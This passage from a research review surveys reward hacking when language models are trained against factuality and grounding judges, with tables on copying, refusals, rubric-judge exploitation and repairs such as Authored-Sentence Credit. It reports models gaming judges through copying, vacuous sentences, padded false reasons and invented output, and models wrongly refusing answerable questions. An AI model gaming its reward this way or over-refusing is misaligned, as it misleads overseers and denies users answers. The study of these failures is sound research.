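| GRPO, KL and copy penalties | 92.0 | 20.2 | 11.8 | 36.9 | 64.5 | 67.4 |
| DPO | 94.6 | 41.8 | 53.4 | 55.7 | 1.7 | 16.9 |
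| DPO, pairs matched on copying | 90.4 | 43.8 | 44.9 | 59.7 | 6.1 | 21.5 |

Without a KL penalty, the reward rose to 98.9, almost its maximum, while answers shrank from 74 words to 14 and exact matches fell by well over a third. After training, 81% of answers contained no sentence the model had written itself, up from 15%. Copying alone does not explain so high a reward, since the judge had accepted only about 96% of the base model's copied sentences. The model presumably also learned to choose sentences the judge was likely to accept and to stop early.

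A KL penalty with β = 0.04 held copying at its original level, but refusals more than doubled and answers became shorter and more vacuous. Refusals rose much more on ELI5 and on ExpertQA, a set of questions written by experts, where the two Qwen models trained this way refused 44–76% of questions, compared with 4–8% before training.

Pham and colleagues tested only one value of β above zero. They argue that no other value would remove these shortcuts, because the optimal policy favors whatever raises *R* at any β. But a larger β could still weaken that preference enough that the shortcuts do little harm.

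The copy penalty subtracts a multiple of the copy share from the reward. The researchers set the multiplier to 0.071, the gap between *s*_c and *s*_a in the model's own samples, so that copying would no longer raise the reward. Copying fell sharply, but the model refused 64.5% of questions. Refusals contain no copied text, and the average reward could not have stayed at 92.0 unless the judge accepted most of them as supported. Across all four models in the study, 47% of the refusals under this penalty were wrong, because the passages answered the question at least in part.

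DPO also increased copying, even when the two answers in each training pair had copy shares that differed by at most two percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B, trained with GRPO and no KL penalty, earned reward by writing vague sentences instead of copying. Its most frequent sentences became "A film was made." and "A song was released." Its reward was 99.8, but its exact match was 0.5.

### Authored-Sentence Credit

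GRPO contributes to the problem by giving every sentence the advantage of the whole answer. This makes copied sentences more likely if they appear in a high-scoring answer, and well-supported authored sentences less likely if they appear in a low-scoring one. Among the base-model sentences whose probability GRPO would change, it would raise the probability of 76% of the authored sentences that were supported and not vacuous, only slightly more than the 72% for copied sentences. For vacuous sentences, the figure was 59%.

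Pham and colleagues' alternative, Authored-Sentence Credit (ASC), scores each sentence separately. A sentence earns nothing if it is copied, if the judge accepts it from the question alone, or if the judge gives a probability *p* of 0.5 or less that the passages support it. Any other sentence earns

1 + log₂ *p*

This is 0.26 for a probability of 0.6, 0.85 for 0.9 and 1 for certainty. The second change is that ASC calculates advantages the way GRPO does, but over all the sentences in the eight answers to a question instead of over the answers. A sentence that fails any of the three tests always gets the lowest advantage in the group, and that advantage is negative if any other sentence earned credit.

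For example, Qwen3.5-9B wrote an ELI5 answer with three supported sentences, but one was copied and another was vacuous. GRPO would give all three an advantage of +0.5. ASC gives −1.0 to the copied and vacuous sentences and +1.0 to the other one.

The next table shows Qwen3.5-9B's average results over five sets of questions, three of which the researchers did not use in training. A Gemma-4-31B judge identified the unsupported authored sentences, and MiniCheck-Flan-T5 counted the supported ones. Neither model was used in training. The "sentence reward" compares sentences as ASC does but gives full credit to any supported sentence, even if it is copied or vacuous.

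| Training | Authored sentences unsupported (%) | Supported authored sentences per answer | Copy share | Words | Refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 4.7 | 2.2 | 28.1 | 97 | 4.9 |
| GRPO, KL penalty | 3.9 | 2.0 | 27.2 | 83 | 23.3 |
| GRPO, KL and copy penalties | 0.9 | 1.2 | 6.2 | 29 | 79.7 |
| Sentence reward | 3.1 | 2.2 | 30.9 | 92 | 11.8 |
| ASC | 2.9 | 3.0 | 22.2 | 109 | 0.2 |

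The model with the lowest error rate here refuses four in five questions. ASC, by contrast, lowered the error rate while the models wrote more. It reduced the share of unsupported authored sentences in all 20 combinations of four models and five question sets, by a median of 38%, and 14 of these reductions were statistically significant. The number of supported authored sentences rose in all 20, by a median of 46%.

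Both tests helped. Without the copy test, Qwen3.5-9B's copy share rose to 33.3%, above the base model's. Without the vacuity test, its error rate on ExpertQA rose from 3.7% to 7.5%.

The 46% increase overstates what readers gain, because some of those sentences replace text that the base model would have copied. Where reference answers were available, the researchers also measured how much of those answers' key points the responses covered, which rose only from 45.0% to 46.8%. ASC does not test relevance, so it can reward filler. For example, when asked about the tax rate on lottery winnings in California, the ASC-trained Qwen3.5-4B correctly answered that the state does not tax winnings from its own lottery, but then added that jackpot winners can choose between a single payment and annual ones. The model trained with only a KL penalty did worse, stating that the passages did not contain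 the answer.

### What people found

For each of 250 ELI5 questions, two graduate-level annotators checked one authored sentence from the base model and one from the ASC-trained model, without knowing which model had written which. Both models were versions of Llama-3.1-8B. The annotators found 33.2% of the base model's sentences unsupported, compared with 24.8% of the ASC-trained model's. The reported p-value of 0.01 implies that the true difference is probably between about 2 and 15 percentage points.

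This confirms that the improvement is real, though the annotators found a smaller one than the Gemma judge did. The error rate fell by 25% in the annotators' ratings and by 38%, from 27.9% to 17.4%, in Gemma's ratings of the same models on ELI5. The two reductions are not strictly comparable, because Gemma scored every authored sentence and the annotators saw one per answer.

Pham and colleagues also checked whether Gemma still agreed with people after the models were trained. It agreed with them on 90.8% of the ASC models' sentences and 85.5% of the base models'. This is good evidence for using Gemma to evaluate these models, but it does not show how accurate the judge used as the reward remained.

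The evidence on whole answers is weaker. In 75 comparisons with the base model, the annotators preferred ASC's answer 22 times and the base model's 12 times. The rest were ties, and the difference could easily be due to chance. They preferred ASC to GRPO with a KL penalty by 28 to 14. Two language models that compared answers rated ASC about equal to the base model, at 51% and 49%.

### Limits of the method

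ASC's copy test only matches strings, so changing one word in every five would get a copied sentence past it. The trained models did not exploit this. In 17 of the 20 combinations they wrote fewer near-copies than the base models did, and their authored sentences were less likely to fall just under the copying threshold. But each model trained for only 922 steps, and a longer run would give it more opportunity to learn this workaround.

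The largest model had 9 billion parameters. The formula for *R* suggests that the incentive to copy shrinks as a model's own sentences become nearly as reliable as its sources, so the incentive may be weaker for larger models. Each baseline also comes from a single training run.

ASC almost eliminates refusals, including justified ones. According to the Gemma judge, 85% of the base models' refusals were on questions that the passages did not answer. The ASC-trained models answered most of these questions anyway, usually with supported statements, but their answers won only 32% of comparisons with the refusals. A system that searches a fixed set of documents will often face such questions, so its developers would need a separate reward for refusing correctly.

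### When readers want quotation

Copying is sometimes useful because quotations are easy to check, and some readers need to check everything. In *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024) had 31 annotators evaluate seven ways of answering 480 questions with citations. Paraphrasing a quoted answer increased the time needed to verify a sentence by over 40%, and some freer answers took three times as long to verify as quotations. The researchers recommend quotation for lawyers searching case documents and clinicians reading patient histories.

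The same annotators found quoted answers less useful. When the question was whether the directors of two films came from the same country, the quoted answer gave four accurate quotations about the films and directors but never answered the question, while a freer version began with "No". Quotations can also mislead when they lose their context. One answer about property rights in India quoted a statement that the source listed only as an option in a multiple-choice question, although the researchers found only 3 such errors in 1,383 citations. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) found a similar tradeoff in deployed products. The more precise a search engine's citations were, the less useful people found its answers, with a correlation of −0.96 across a small number of systems.

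Some developers deliberately train models to quote. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022), Menick, Trebacz and colleagues used reinforcement learning from human preferences to train a 280-billion-parameter model to cite specific evidence for its answers. *Verifiable by Design* (2024) uses DPO to make a model quote more. *ACL-Verbatim* (2026) answers questions about more than 100,000 research papers with passages extracted from them. Its extractor cannot invent findings, but it can omit them, and on test questions it recovered only 45% of the words that annotators had marked as relevant.

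*Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (Long, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used DPO to make RAG models copy more, with training pairs built from only 365 questions. The researchers filtered the training answers for relevance and fluency as well as for faithfulness and copying. They then tested the models on passages that contradict well-known facts, counting an answer as correct if it followed the passage. Llama-3-8B reached 92.8% accuracy on this test, compared with 80.2% for the best earlier method. Accuracy also improved when the passages were true. The researchers warn that a model trained this way may repeat errors and biases in its sources.

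In Pham and colleagues' experiments, the model that copied most wrote only 14 words per answer and lost 18 points of exact match, so the base model would have been better even for a reader who wanted quotations. This gives reason to doubt their suggestion that a plain faithfulness reward already provides verbatim quotation where users prefer it.

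## Learning the judge's mistakes

The shortcuts described so far would work even against a judge that never erred. A policy can also raise its score with false or unsupported statements that the judge accepts. Judges often err in regular ways, and they tend to be lenient toward sentences worded like the source. If the source says that a singer won a prize in 1998 after two earlier nominations, and a model writes that she won it in 1996 after two earlier nominations, a judge that relies on matching words may miss the wrong year.

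### How a rare false accept spreads

Suppose a model answers one question many times and receives a reward of 1 when the judge accepts an answer and 0 otherwise. Before training, 20% of its answers are right, 2% give the wrong year in wording that resembles the source, and 78% are wrong in other ways. The judge accepts only the first two groups, so its false-accept rate is 2.5% (2 of every 80 wrong answers), which would look good in a validation study.

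Now GRPO samples eight answers, and the judge accepts only one, which has the wrong year. The average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the false answer gets an advantage of +2.6 and each of the others gets −0.4. The update makes the false answer and the phrasing habits that produced it more likely. The policy then samples that answer more often, the judge accepts it again, and the cycle repeats, even if the model has no plan to deceive anyone.

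However, every accepted answer, right or wrong, gains by the same factor, as under Binary RAR, so only accepted answers remain as the KL penalty weakens. The policy ends up right 91% of the time (20 out of 22), up from 20%, and gives the wrong year 9% of the time, four and a half times as often as before. The judge's false-accept rate rises from 2.5% to 100%, because the only wrong answers left are those it accepts. A rising false-accept rate is therefore weak evidence of harm. The false share of accepted answers is more informative, and here it is 9% throughout.

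The same judge does much worse on a question the model rarely answers correctly. If 0.1% of the base model's answers are right and 2% are source-like errors, the trained policy gives the false answer 95% of the time and still earns a perfect reward. Judges' mistakes should therefore matter most on obscure topics, where readers are also least able to spot them.

*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) describes this ideal case as a filter. At the optimum, training changes how often the policy gives accepted answers to each prompt, but not the relative frequencies of those answers.

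### Random and systematic errors

Random errors by the judge mostly just weaken the learning signal, because they don't reward any one kind of wrong answer more than another. A judge with the same error rate can instead make systematic errors, concentrated on answers that share a recognizable feature, and the policy can learn to produce answers with that feature.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared the two on sums of decimal numbers, where a program can compute the right answer. With exact checking, training raised the models' accuracy from about 20% to 90%. The researchers then added errors to the checker. Moderate random errors slowed training but hardly changed the final accuracy. When the checker also accepted answers within a set distance of the right one, its false-accept rate approached 100% by about training step 50. Almost every answer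 then earned the reward, so the model had little to learn from, and accuracy stopped rising at a mediocre level.

In two experiments, the checker accepted any answer containing a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the model put it at the start of mostly correct working, and accuracy leveled off. When it was "python", the model began writing code and inventing its output, and accuracy fell to nearly zero. For example, it gave about −33.05 for 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which equals 79.637.

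Egashira and colleagues explain the difference with what they call a feature's conditional advantage, which is how much better or worse than average answers with that feature score when graded correctly. A judge that accepts answers with a common feature tends to cause collapse if the feature's conditional advantage is negative. A rare feature with a negative conditional advantage usually fades, because right answers outcompete it before it spreads.

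The checker's initial error rate did little to predict how training would end. When the researchers halved the range of wrong answers it accepted, to only those above the right answer or only those below it, the checker made fewer mistakes at the start, but training ended worse. Rejecting correct answers did less damage than accepting wrong ones. A checker that rejected every correct answer written in English only delayed training. Qwen learned to reply in Chinese, and OLMo learned to get past the language detector with repetitive English words.

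Claims that imperfect judges are good enough rest largely on tests with random errors. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B to write short programs and, for some prompts, reversed the test results of every answer. With reversals on up to 20% of prompts, the average score stayed within one point of the 89.0% from training without reversals, although the confidence interval at 20% includes a loss of 2.9 points. This kind of noise does especially little harm, because a reversal flips the sign of the advantages for the whole group of answers to a prompt, and the correct groups outweigh the reversed ones. Flipping the results of individual answers at a rate of 10% appeared to lower the score more.

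Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with language models that predicted whether the code would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's best score was 87.1%. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the policy's score peaked at 70.4% and then fell to 65.2%, while the judge's reward kept rising. Both judges recognized over 90% of correct results, but a larger share of the smaller one's approvals were wrong. Each figure comes from one run, and the two judges scored different policies, so the comparison does not establish that wrong approvals caused the lower scores.

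### When the false share grows

Real training departs from the filter in two ways. The first is that gradient steps favor whatever is already common. Li and colleagues show that when a policy has separate parameters for each prompt, the logarithm of the ratio between two accepted answers' probabilities, π₁ and π₂, changes at a rate proportional to

(π₁ − π₂)(1 − *V*)

where *V* is the share of answers accepted. In the singer example, right answers start at 20% and the wrong year at 2%, so if each is a single answer, the right one pulls further ahead. On the obscure question, the wrong year starts ahead and gains.

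Moya and colleagues derive a more general condition for a fixed checker that never rejects a correct answer. The false share shrinks only if "correctness-to-hack leakage" is negative and outweighs what they call hack bias. Hack bias always pushes the false share up, and it strengthens as that share grows. Leakage can push in either direction. It is positive when the change that moves a policy from rejected answers toward correct ones also favors accepted errors over correct answers. For a factuality judge, learning to write in a confident, source-like style might be such a change.

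In the simulations, the outcome depended heavily on what share of accepted answers were false at the start. At 10%, reward and correctness rose together. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout.

The second departure occurs because prompts share parameters, so training on one prompt changes the answers to others. Li and colleagues studied this with 64 single-digit multiplication problems and a tiny model for which they could calculate the probability of every answer. Before training, about 13% of the answers the checker accepted were false. When the checker accepted each wrong answer on only one problem, training cut that share to 2.5%, because it penalized the same answer on the other 63. When the checker accepted one wrong answer on all 64 problems, the share ended at 16% on average but varied widely between runs. Under GRPO, it rose by 66 percentage points.

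Which mistakes a developer fixes can therefore matter more than how many. Li and colleagues compared two repairs that removed the same number of false accepts. Fixing the error that the model could exploit on every problem left the trained model 8 points more accurate than fixing the scattered errors, and 38 points more accurate at a higher learning rate. Adding a KL penalty did not replace fixing the judge. When the judge had scattered errors, a penalty with β = 0.3 held the false share at the base model's level, which blocked the improvement that training would otherwise have brought, and accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1%.

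An experiment by Moya and colleagues fits this account. Their model had to replace a string of digits according to rules, but the checker tested only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, so an answer copied from the hint was wrong but always passed. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on a mix of 30% correct answers, 30% accepted errors and 40% rejected answers. If training had simply filtered out the rejected answers, about half of the accepted ones would have been correct. After GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of answers, and 2.2% were correct. When the researchers audited a quarter of the accepted answers and used the results to correct training, the share of correct answers was 95.2%.

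When a factuality judge misreads one web page, the mistake resembles the scattered errors, since the policy can exploit it on only a few prompts. Leniency toward a style of writing is more dangerous because it applies to every prompt.

### A weak judge and a stronger panel

All of those experiments had an exact answer to compare with. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) studied open-ended medical and science questions, where the best available reference was a panel of stronger judges. Each question came with a weighted list of criteria, and a training judge decided which ones the answer met. The panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers but did not influence training.

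The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct against a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and separately against a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. On the untrained model's answers, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong judge agreed on 92% of each.

Their main measure is P(incorrect | newly credited), calculated at checkpoints 25 training steps apart. A criterion is newly credited if the training judge credits it at the current checkpoint but did not at the previous one. The measure is the share of these criteria, by weight, that the panel unanimously rejects. A small invented example shows the calculation.

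| Criterion | Weight | Judge, previous checkpoint | Judge, now | Panel members accepting it now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the starting dose | 5 | no | yes | 3 |
| Recommends a kidney test and a repeat in three months | 4 | no | yes | 0 |
| Warns against alcohol | 2 | no | yes | 1 |
| Advises seeing a doctor if symptoms worsen | 3 | yes | yes | 0 |
| Names two side effects | 3 | no | no | 0 |

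The judge newly credits the dose, the kidney test and the alcohol warning, which have a total weight of 11. The panel unanimously rejects only the kidney test, which has a weight of 4, perhaps because the answer never mentions repeating it. The result is 4/11, or 36%. Two panel members also rejected the alcohol warning, but it does not count as incorrect because the measure requires a unanimous rejection, which makes it conservative. The advice about seeing a doctor does not count either, because that mistake by the judge is not new.

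With the weak judge, the figure rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. The judge's reward climbed steeply while the panel's leveled off. With the strong judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21% for medicine and between 19% and 28% for science, with no upward trend. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak judge in much the same way as the 7-billion-parameter policy.

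This measure can rise even when the policy isn't learning the judge's mistakes. A policy may run out of real improvements while the judge keeps making mistakes at a steady rate, which raises the incorrect share of new credits. A judge that scores a borderline criterion inconsistently also creates new credits without any change in the answer. But results on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, support the explanation that the policy learned the weak judge's mistakes. Under that judge, the policy's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, whereas under the strong judge it improved until the end.

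Mahmoud and colleagues classified 53,447 of these mistakes with help from GPT-5.4. In 36% of cases, the judge gave credit for a criterion with several parts when the answer met only some of them. In 35%, it treated something the answer had left unsaid as stated, and in 29% it accepted a related but different point. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, with nearly the same proportions of each kind. Training increased the number of mistakes but didn't change their kinds, so a developer could have learned from the early checkpoints what kinds to expect.

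The researchers also found a warning sign that doesn't require a panel. They had the policy write answers with the criteria in view, then measured how much less probable those answers were under the policy without the criteria. This gap stopped narrowing within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. It tracked that score closely in all four main runs, but it can't guarantee a warning, because Moya and colleagues proved that the training record alone does not always reveal accepted errors.

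A better judge did not make the answers more truthful. After medical training with the strong judge, the panel models preferred the trained model on 86% of prompts when they used the criteria, but preferred the base model on 78% when they judged without them. Their ratings of factual correctness fell by 0.85 on a seven-point scale. As with Ryu and colleagues' rubrics, the criteria mostly rewarded including something (about 90% of their weight) rather than avoiding errors or unwanted content (9%).

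### Training beside an exact oracle

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) did not need a panel. Their 4-billion-parameter model explained why an access policy had allowed or blocked a request, based on ten features such as the user's role and the tool requested. The policies were small enough for a program to compute which features determined each decision. This program served as an oracle, scoring every explanation from 0 to 1 while the model trained on a degraded reward.

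One such reward measured only whether the features an explanation cited were enough to determine the decision. Citing extra features never lowers this reward, so the model added unnecessary ones. A typical explanation late in training cited eight features when only three had determined the decision, so five of its reasons were false. In one run, the degraded reward reached 0.94 on held-out cases while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667.

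Before training, the researchers measured each reward's selection error, which is how often it scored the worse of two explanations higher. A tie counted as half an error. Where a table cell has two figures, they come from separate runs.

| Training reward | Selection error | True score after training (0.731 before) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Cited features are enough to fix the decision | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
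| Recall of the true reasons, with no penalty for extras | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Right decision, whatever the reasons | 0.504 | 0.714 |
| Random errors on 5% of features | 0.043 | 0.821 |
| Random errors on 15% of features | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Random errors on 30% of features | 0.308 | 0.641 |

Random errors at a rate of 15% did nearly as much damage as the reward that encouraged padding, partly because a 15% error rate on each of ten features corrupts about 80% of explanations. But the reported reward fell below the true score when errors were random, which would have alerted a developer, while the padding rewards produced a reported reward that was close to perfect.

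A reward can also give inaccurate absolute scores without harming training. Models trained on rewards based on an outdated version of the policy reached true scores of 0.875 and 0.840, about as good as exact training. Training with a language model as the judge did about as well, at 0.865, even though the judge overrated explanations at the start. The judge mostly ranked explanations correctly, and GRPO-style training depends on comparisons within a group.

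Arunkumar and colleagues fitted a formula in which damage is proportional to selection error times the share of training steps that carry any signal. The constant of proportionality was 2.3 times as large for rewards that overrate answers as for those that underrate them. When they repeated the work with different software and models, the constants changed and the padding reward did much less damage, between 0.017 and 0.096 instead of 0.218. The direction of the result is more trustworthy than its size, because the padding reward was still harmful in all ten repeat runs, and by more than two standard errors in seven of them.

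### What carries over to claim checking

None of these experiments trained a model on a factuality metric. Arithmetic, digit replacement, programming and access policies all have answers a program can check. The medical and science study comes closest because a language model judged free text, but mostly on whether the text mentioned particular points.

The basic mechanism should carry over, since it requires only a judge that accepts some false content and a policy that can learn to produce it, but the rates and thresholds should differ. In an answer with 20 claims, one false accept raises factual precision by 0.05, much less than it could raise a binary reward. This smaller gain gives some protection, but GRPO weakens it, because dividing by the group's standard deviation turns a small difference into a large advantage when the answers otherwise score alike. A claim judge's mistakes also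 depend partly on the search results, so more of them are probably specific to one prompt.

A literature search found no study that tracks a claim judge's false-accept rate across checkpoints of a policy trained against it. Egashira and colleagues tracked this rate for arithmetic, and Plesner and colleagues tracked their judges' precision and recall for code. Factuality researchers have mostly tried to prevent false accepts.

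### Conservative reward models

If false accepts do more harm than false rejects, a reward should err on the low side. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, applied this idea to biographies and to plots of books and films. Scoring every answer with FActScore during training was too slow and expensive, so they used it to label a set of examples and trained a reward model to predict the labels without looking anything up. The reward added 2 points for each true fact and subtracted 3 for each false one.

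Those values set the same threshold as Liu and Wang's reward, a 60% chance of being true. Suppose an invented detail about an obscure film has a 30% chance of being true. Its expected value is 2 × 0.3 − 3 × 0.7 = −1.5, so the policy should leave it out. If the reward model estimates the chance at 70%, the expected value becomes +0.5, and training teaches the policy to make up such details.

Kang and colleagues found that reward models give answers on unfamiliar topics the kind of scores that such answers received in their training data. They trained a standard reward model, based on Llama 2 7B, on answers by GPT-3.5, which contained many correct facts that Llama 2 7B had not learned. The reward model therefore learned to give high scores to facts it could not assess. They trained the conservative version on Llama 2's own answers, which are mostly wrong on topics unfamiliar to Llama 2, so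 it learned to give low scores on those topics.

| Training | Biographies, share of facts that are true | Plots, share of facts that are true |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Reinforcement learning, standard reward model | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Reinforcement learning, conservative reward model | 0.64 | 0.80 |

The two reinforcement learning runs produced about the same number of true facts, but the one that used the conservative reward model produced far fewer false ones. When asked about the puppet show *Sam and Friends*, the model from ordinary fine-tuning invented a yellow dog and a boy named Jimmy, while the conservatively trained model wrote only that the show was a series of short films featuring puppets.

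Low scores on unfamiliar topics may not fully explain the result. Llama 2's answers are also closer than GPT-3.5's to the text that the reward model had to score during training, which would have helped even without a bias toward low scores. In addition, FActScore both labeled the training examples and measured the results. The experiment shows that a conservative reward model uses FActScore's judgments more faithfully, but any false claims that FActScore accepts would count as successes in both training and evaluation.

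### Training the detector alongside a generator

Another approach is to keep improving the judge on new mistakes. In *Hallucination Self-Play* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), two copies of a small model take turns training. One copy, the generator, writes answers that a supplied document does not support, and the other, the detector, learns to catch them. The detector checks each answer ten times. If it catches the error in three of those checks, the generator earns a reward of 0.7, and if it catches it in nine, the generator earns 0.1.

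The generator soon learned to write faithful answers, which the detector rightly passed, and still received the reward for fooling it. The researchers then rewarded only answers that omitted the known correct answer or named something absent from the question and document. The generator began producing refusals and empty replies, so they penalized those as well. In manual checks of ten answers each, none contained a real error without the reward conditions, and nine did with the full set of safeguards.

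After three rounds, a 7-billion-parameter detector caught 72.4% of the flawed answers in RAGTruth, compared with 63.1% for a version trained only on human labels. The share of its alarms that were correct was slightly lower, at 77.2% compared with 79.6%. The generator had to keep changing for this to work. In a test with a 4-billion-parameter detector on a broader benchmark, a second round with a fixed generator lowered the average score from 83.3 to 73.6, while a second round with an evolving generator raised it from 83.8 to 84.4.

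The generator gets no reward for an error that the detector misses in all ten runs, because the researchers want examples that are hard but learnable. An error that the detector catches 5% of the time still has a 60% chance of being missed in all ten and earning no reward. The detector therefore gets little practice on the mistakes it almost always accepts, which are the ones that most benefit a policy trained against it. Yang and colleagues trained their generator to write errors and tested the detector on existing benchmarks, so they did not measure how well the detector would work as the reward for a model meant to be truthful.

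## What human checks of metric-trained models have found

The experiments on judges' mistakes used exact answers or stronger models to check whether training had worked. People can also rate the trained model's answers. Few researchers have done this for factuality metrics, so some of the best evidence comes from summarization and translation, where human ratings are more common.

### FactTune

The first prominent case is FactTune, the method with which Tian and colleagues introduced preference tuning on factuality scores. They chose 463 well-known people and 295 medical conditions with Wikipedia articles. Llama 1 7B wrote ten short biographies of each person and six answers to each of six questions about each condition. The researchers scored these responses with FActScore and paired responses to the same prompt, discarding ties, as Lin and colleagues later did. The 288 people and 150 conditions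 set aside for training allowed up to 12,960 biography pairs and 13,500 medical pairs.

The researchers also tried a score that needs no outside evidence. GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, and Llama 1 answered it 20 times. The claim's score depended on how consistent those answers were, so a false claim would score well if Llama 1 consistently repeated it.

The table gives the average number of correct and wrong facts per answer, as counted by FActScore. The base models had learned to imitate the sampled answers, good and bad, before DPO began.

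| Model and training | Biographies: correct | Wrong | Share correct | Medical: correct | Wrong | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1, base | 13.5 | 6.5 | 0.696 | 10.0 | 6.9 | 0.600 |
| Llama 1, FActScore pairs | 14.5 | 3.7 | 0.812 | 12.6 | 4.2 | 0.746 |
| Llama 1, confidence pairs | 9.7 | 2.4 | 0.819 | 11.5 | 5.6 | 0.668 |
| Llama 2, base | 13.5 | 6.5 | 0.687 | 10.7 | 6.2 | 0.627 |
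| Llama 2, FActScore pairs | 19.3 | 2.8 | 0.880 | 13.3 | 3.0 | 0.809 |
| Llama 2, confidence pairs | 11.7 | 3.5 | 0.783 | 12.9 | 5.3 | 0.706 |

Training on FActScore pairs cut wrong facts by 39–57% and increased correct facts in all four cases, so these models did not raise their scores by writing less. Training on confidence pairs did shorten the biographies, and correct facts fell by 28% for Llama 1. Llama 2 Chat, which was already tuned on human preferences, gained only about five points on each task from training on FActScore pairs.

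The models' style got worse. GPT-4 judged the FActScore-tuned model more fluent than the base model on only 33 of 100 samples, and the researchers noticed biographies that listed accurate facts out of chronological order. In a sample biography of the filmmaker Greta Gerwig, the tuned model added her birth year, which the base model had left out. But it credited her with a Best Actress nomination for *Lady Bird*, which she directed but did not appear in. It also named *Frances Ha* and *Mistress America* twice, the second time wrongly as films she directed.

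### People's counts and FActScore's

To test for overoptimization, Tian and colleagues hired raters through the website Prolific. Each rater received a prompt, a response and the title of the Wikipedia article to check it against, then counted the facts in the response and how many were incorrect. The check covered 25 responses per model, from Llama 1 before and after tuning on FActScore pairs.

| Responses | Scored by | Base model | Tuned model | Gain |
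|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | People | 0.582 | 0.846 | 0.264 |
| Biographies | FActScore | 0.669 | 0.921 | 0.252 |
| Medical answers | People | 0.662 | 0.838 | 0.176 |
| Medical answers | FActScore | 0.534 | 0.806 | 0.272 |

On biographies, people found a gain of 26 points and FActScore showed one of 25. FActScore was about nine points too high before training and eight points too high afterwards, so the error barely affected the measured gain. On medical answers, people found a gain of 18 points and FActScore showed one of 27, so about a third of the metric's gain did not appear in the human counts. FActScore had been 13 points too low for the base model's medical answers but only three points too low for the tuned model's.

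This ten-point discrepancy could be an early sign of overoptimization, or it could be chance. If the accuracy of single responses has a standard deviation of 20 points (a guess), a gain measured on 25 responses per model has a margin of error of about 11 points. The medical answers that people rated also seem atypical. FActScore rose by 27 points on them but by only 15 on the full test set. In the paper's first version, which included the same human results, the rise on the full test set was only eight points.

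The check is still good evidence against gross overoptimization. If training had mainly taught the model to raise its FActScore without making its answers more accurate, people would not have found gains this large on both tasks. The theory also predicts this result when optimization pressure is fairly mild, as it was here because FActScore had scored only answers written before DPO began.

The raters' results are much weaker evidence that the metric stayed accurate. Raters counted facts themselves, so one might count a single fact in a sentence from which FActScore extracted four claims. Nobody checked the metric's verdicts against the raters' for each claim, so the judge's false-accept rate is unknown both before and after training. The raters also used the same Wikipedia articles as the metric and would therefore have shared its blind spots.

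No one rated usefulness either. The only protection against filler was a relevance check by GPT-3.5, and the researchers dropped it for biographies because almost every fact was about the right person. Jiang and colleagues' trivial biographies would have passed that check, and a rater who counted their facts would have found them highly accurate. The human comparison also covered only two models per task and left out Llama 2, which had the largest gains on the metric.

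Tian and colleagues ran a second check in which GPT-4 counted the errors in each response. The average counts from GPT-4 and FActScore rose and fell together across the base model and the two tuned models on both tasks. They concluded that the improvements did not come from exploiting the evaluation. However, the plot contains only six averages, and averages can agree even when the two measures disagree about many individual answers.

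### An entailment reward for summaries

Roit and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, asked people a wider range of questions about summaries from a model trained with online reinforcement learning. The model wrote one-sentence summaries of BBC articles, and its reward was log *p*, where *p* is an entailment model's estimate of the probability that the article implies the summary.

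The researchers gave the reward a weight of 1 − α and the KL penalty a weight of α, which is equivalent to setting β to α/(1 − α). When α is 0.1, β is 0.11, and the optimal policy multiplies each summary's original probability by *p*⁹. This multiplier is about 320 times as large for a summary with *p* = 0.95 as for one with *p* = 0.5. When α is 0.2, the exponent is 4 and the multiplier is only about 13 times as large.

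Raters answered four yes-or-no questions about summaries of 100 test articles, with three raters per summary. They were told to answer "no" for even slight faults. The table leaves out the question on comprehensibility, where every model scored at least 96%. "Filtered" means ordinary fine-tuning on only the training summaries that the judge accepted.

| Training | Judge accepts (%) | People find it supported (%) | Captures main idea (%) | Concise (%) | Length |
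|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63.9 | 27.3 | 61.6 | 35.0 | 21.7 |
| Filtered | 74.5 | 31.3 | 61.3 | 34.3 | 20.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.2 | 83.2 | 39.0 | 70.6 | 45.3 | 20.1 |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.1 | 94.7 | 56.6 | 78.0 | 61.0 | 17.7 |

The judge was far too lenient throughout, yet training against it more than doubled the share of summaries that people found fully supported. The model with the weaker KL penalty did best on all three human measures in the table, but it also used a higher sampling temperature, so the weaker penalty may not fully explain the result. The reported margins of error, about five points, were calculated as if the three ratings of each summary were independent, but a gain of 29 points would exceed even much wider margins.

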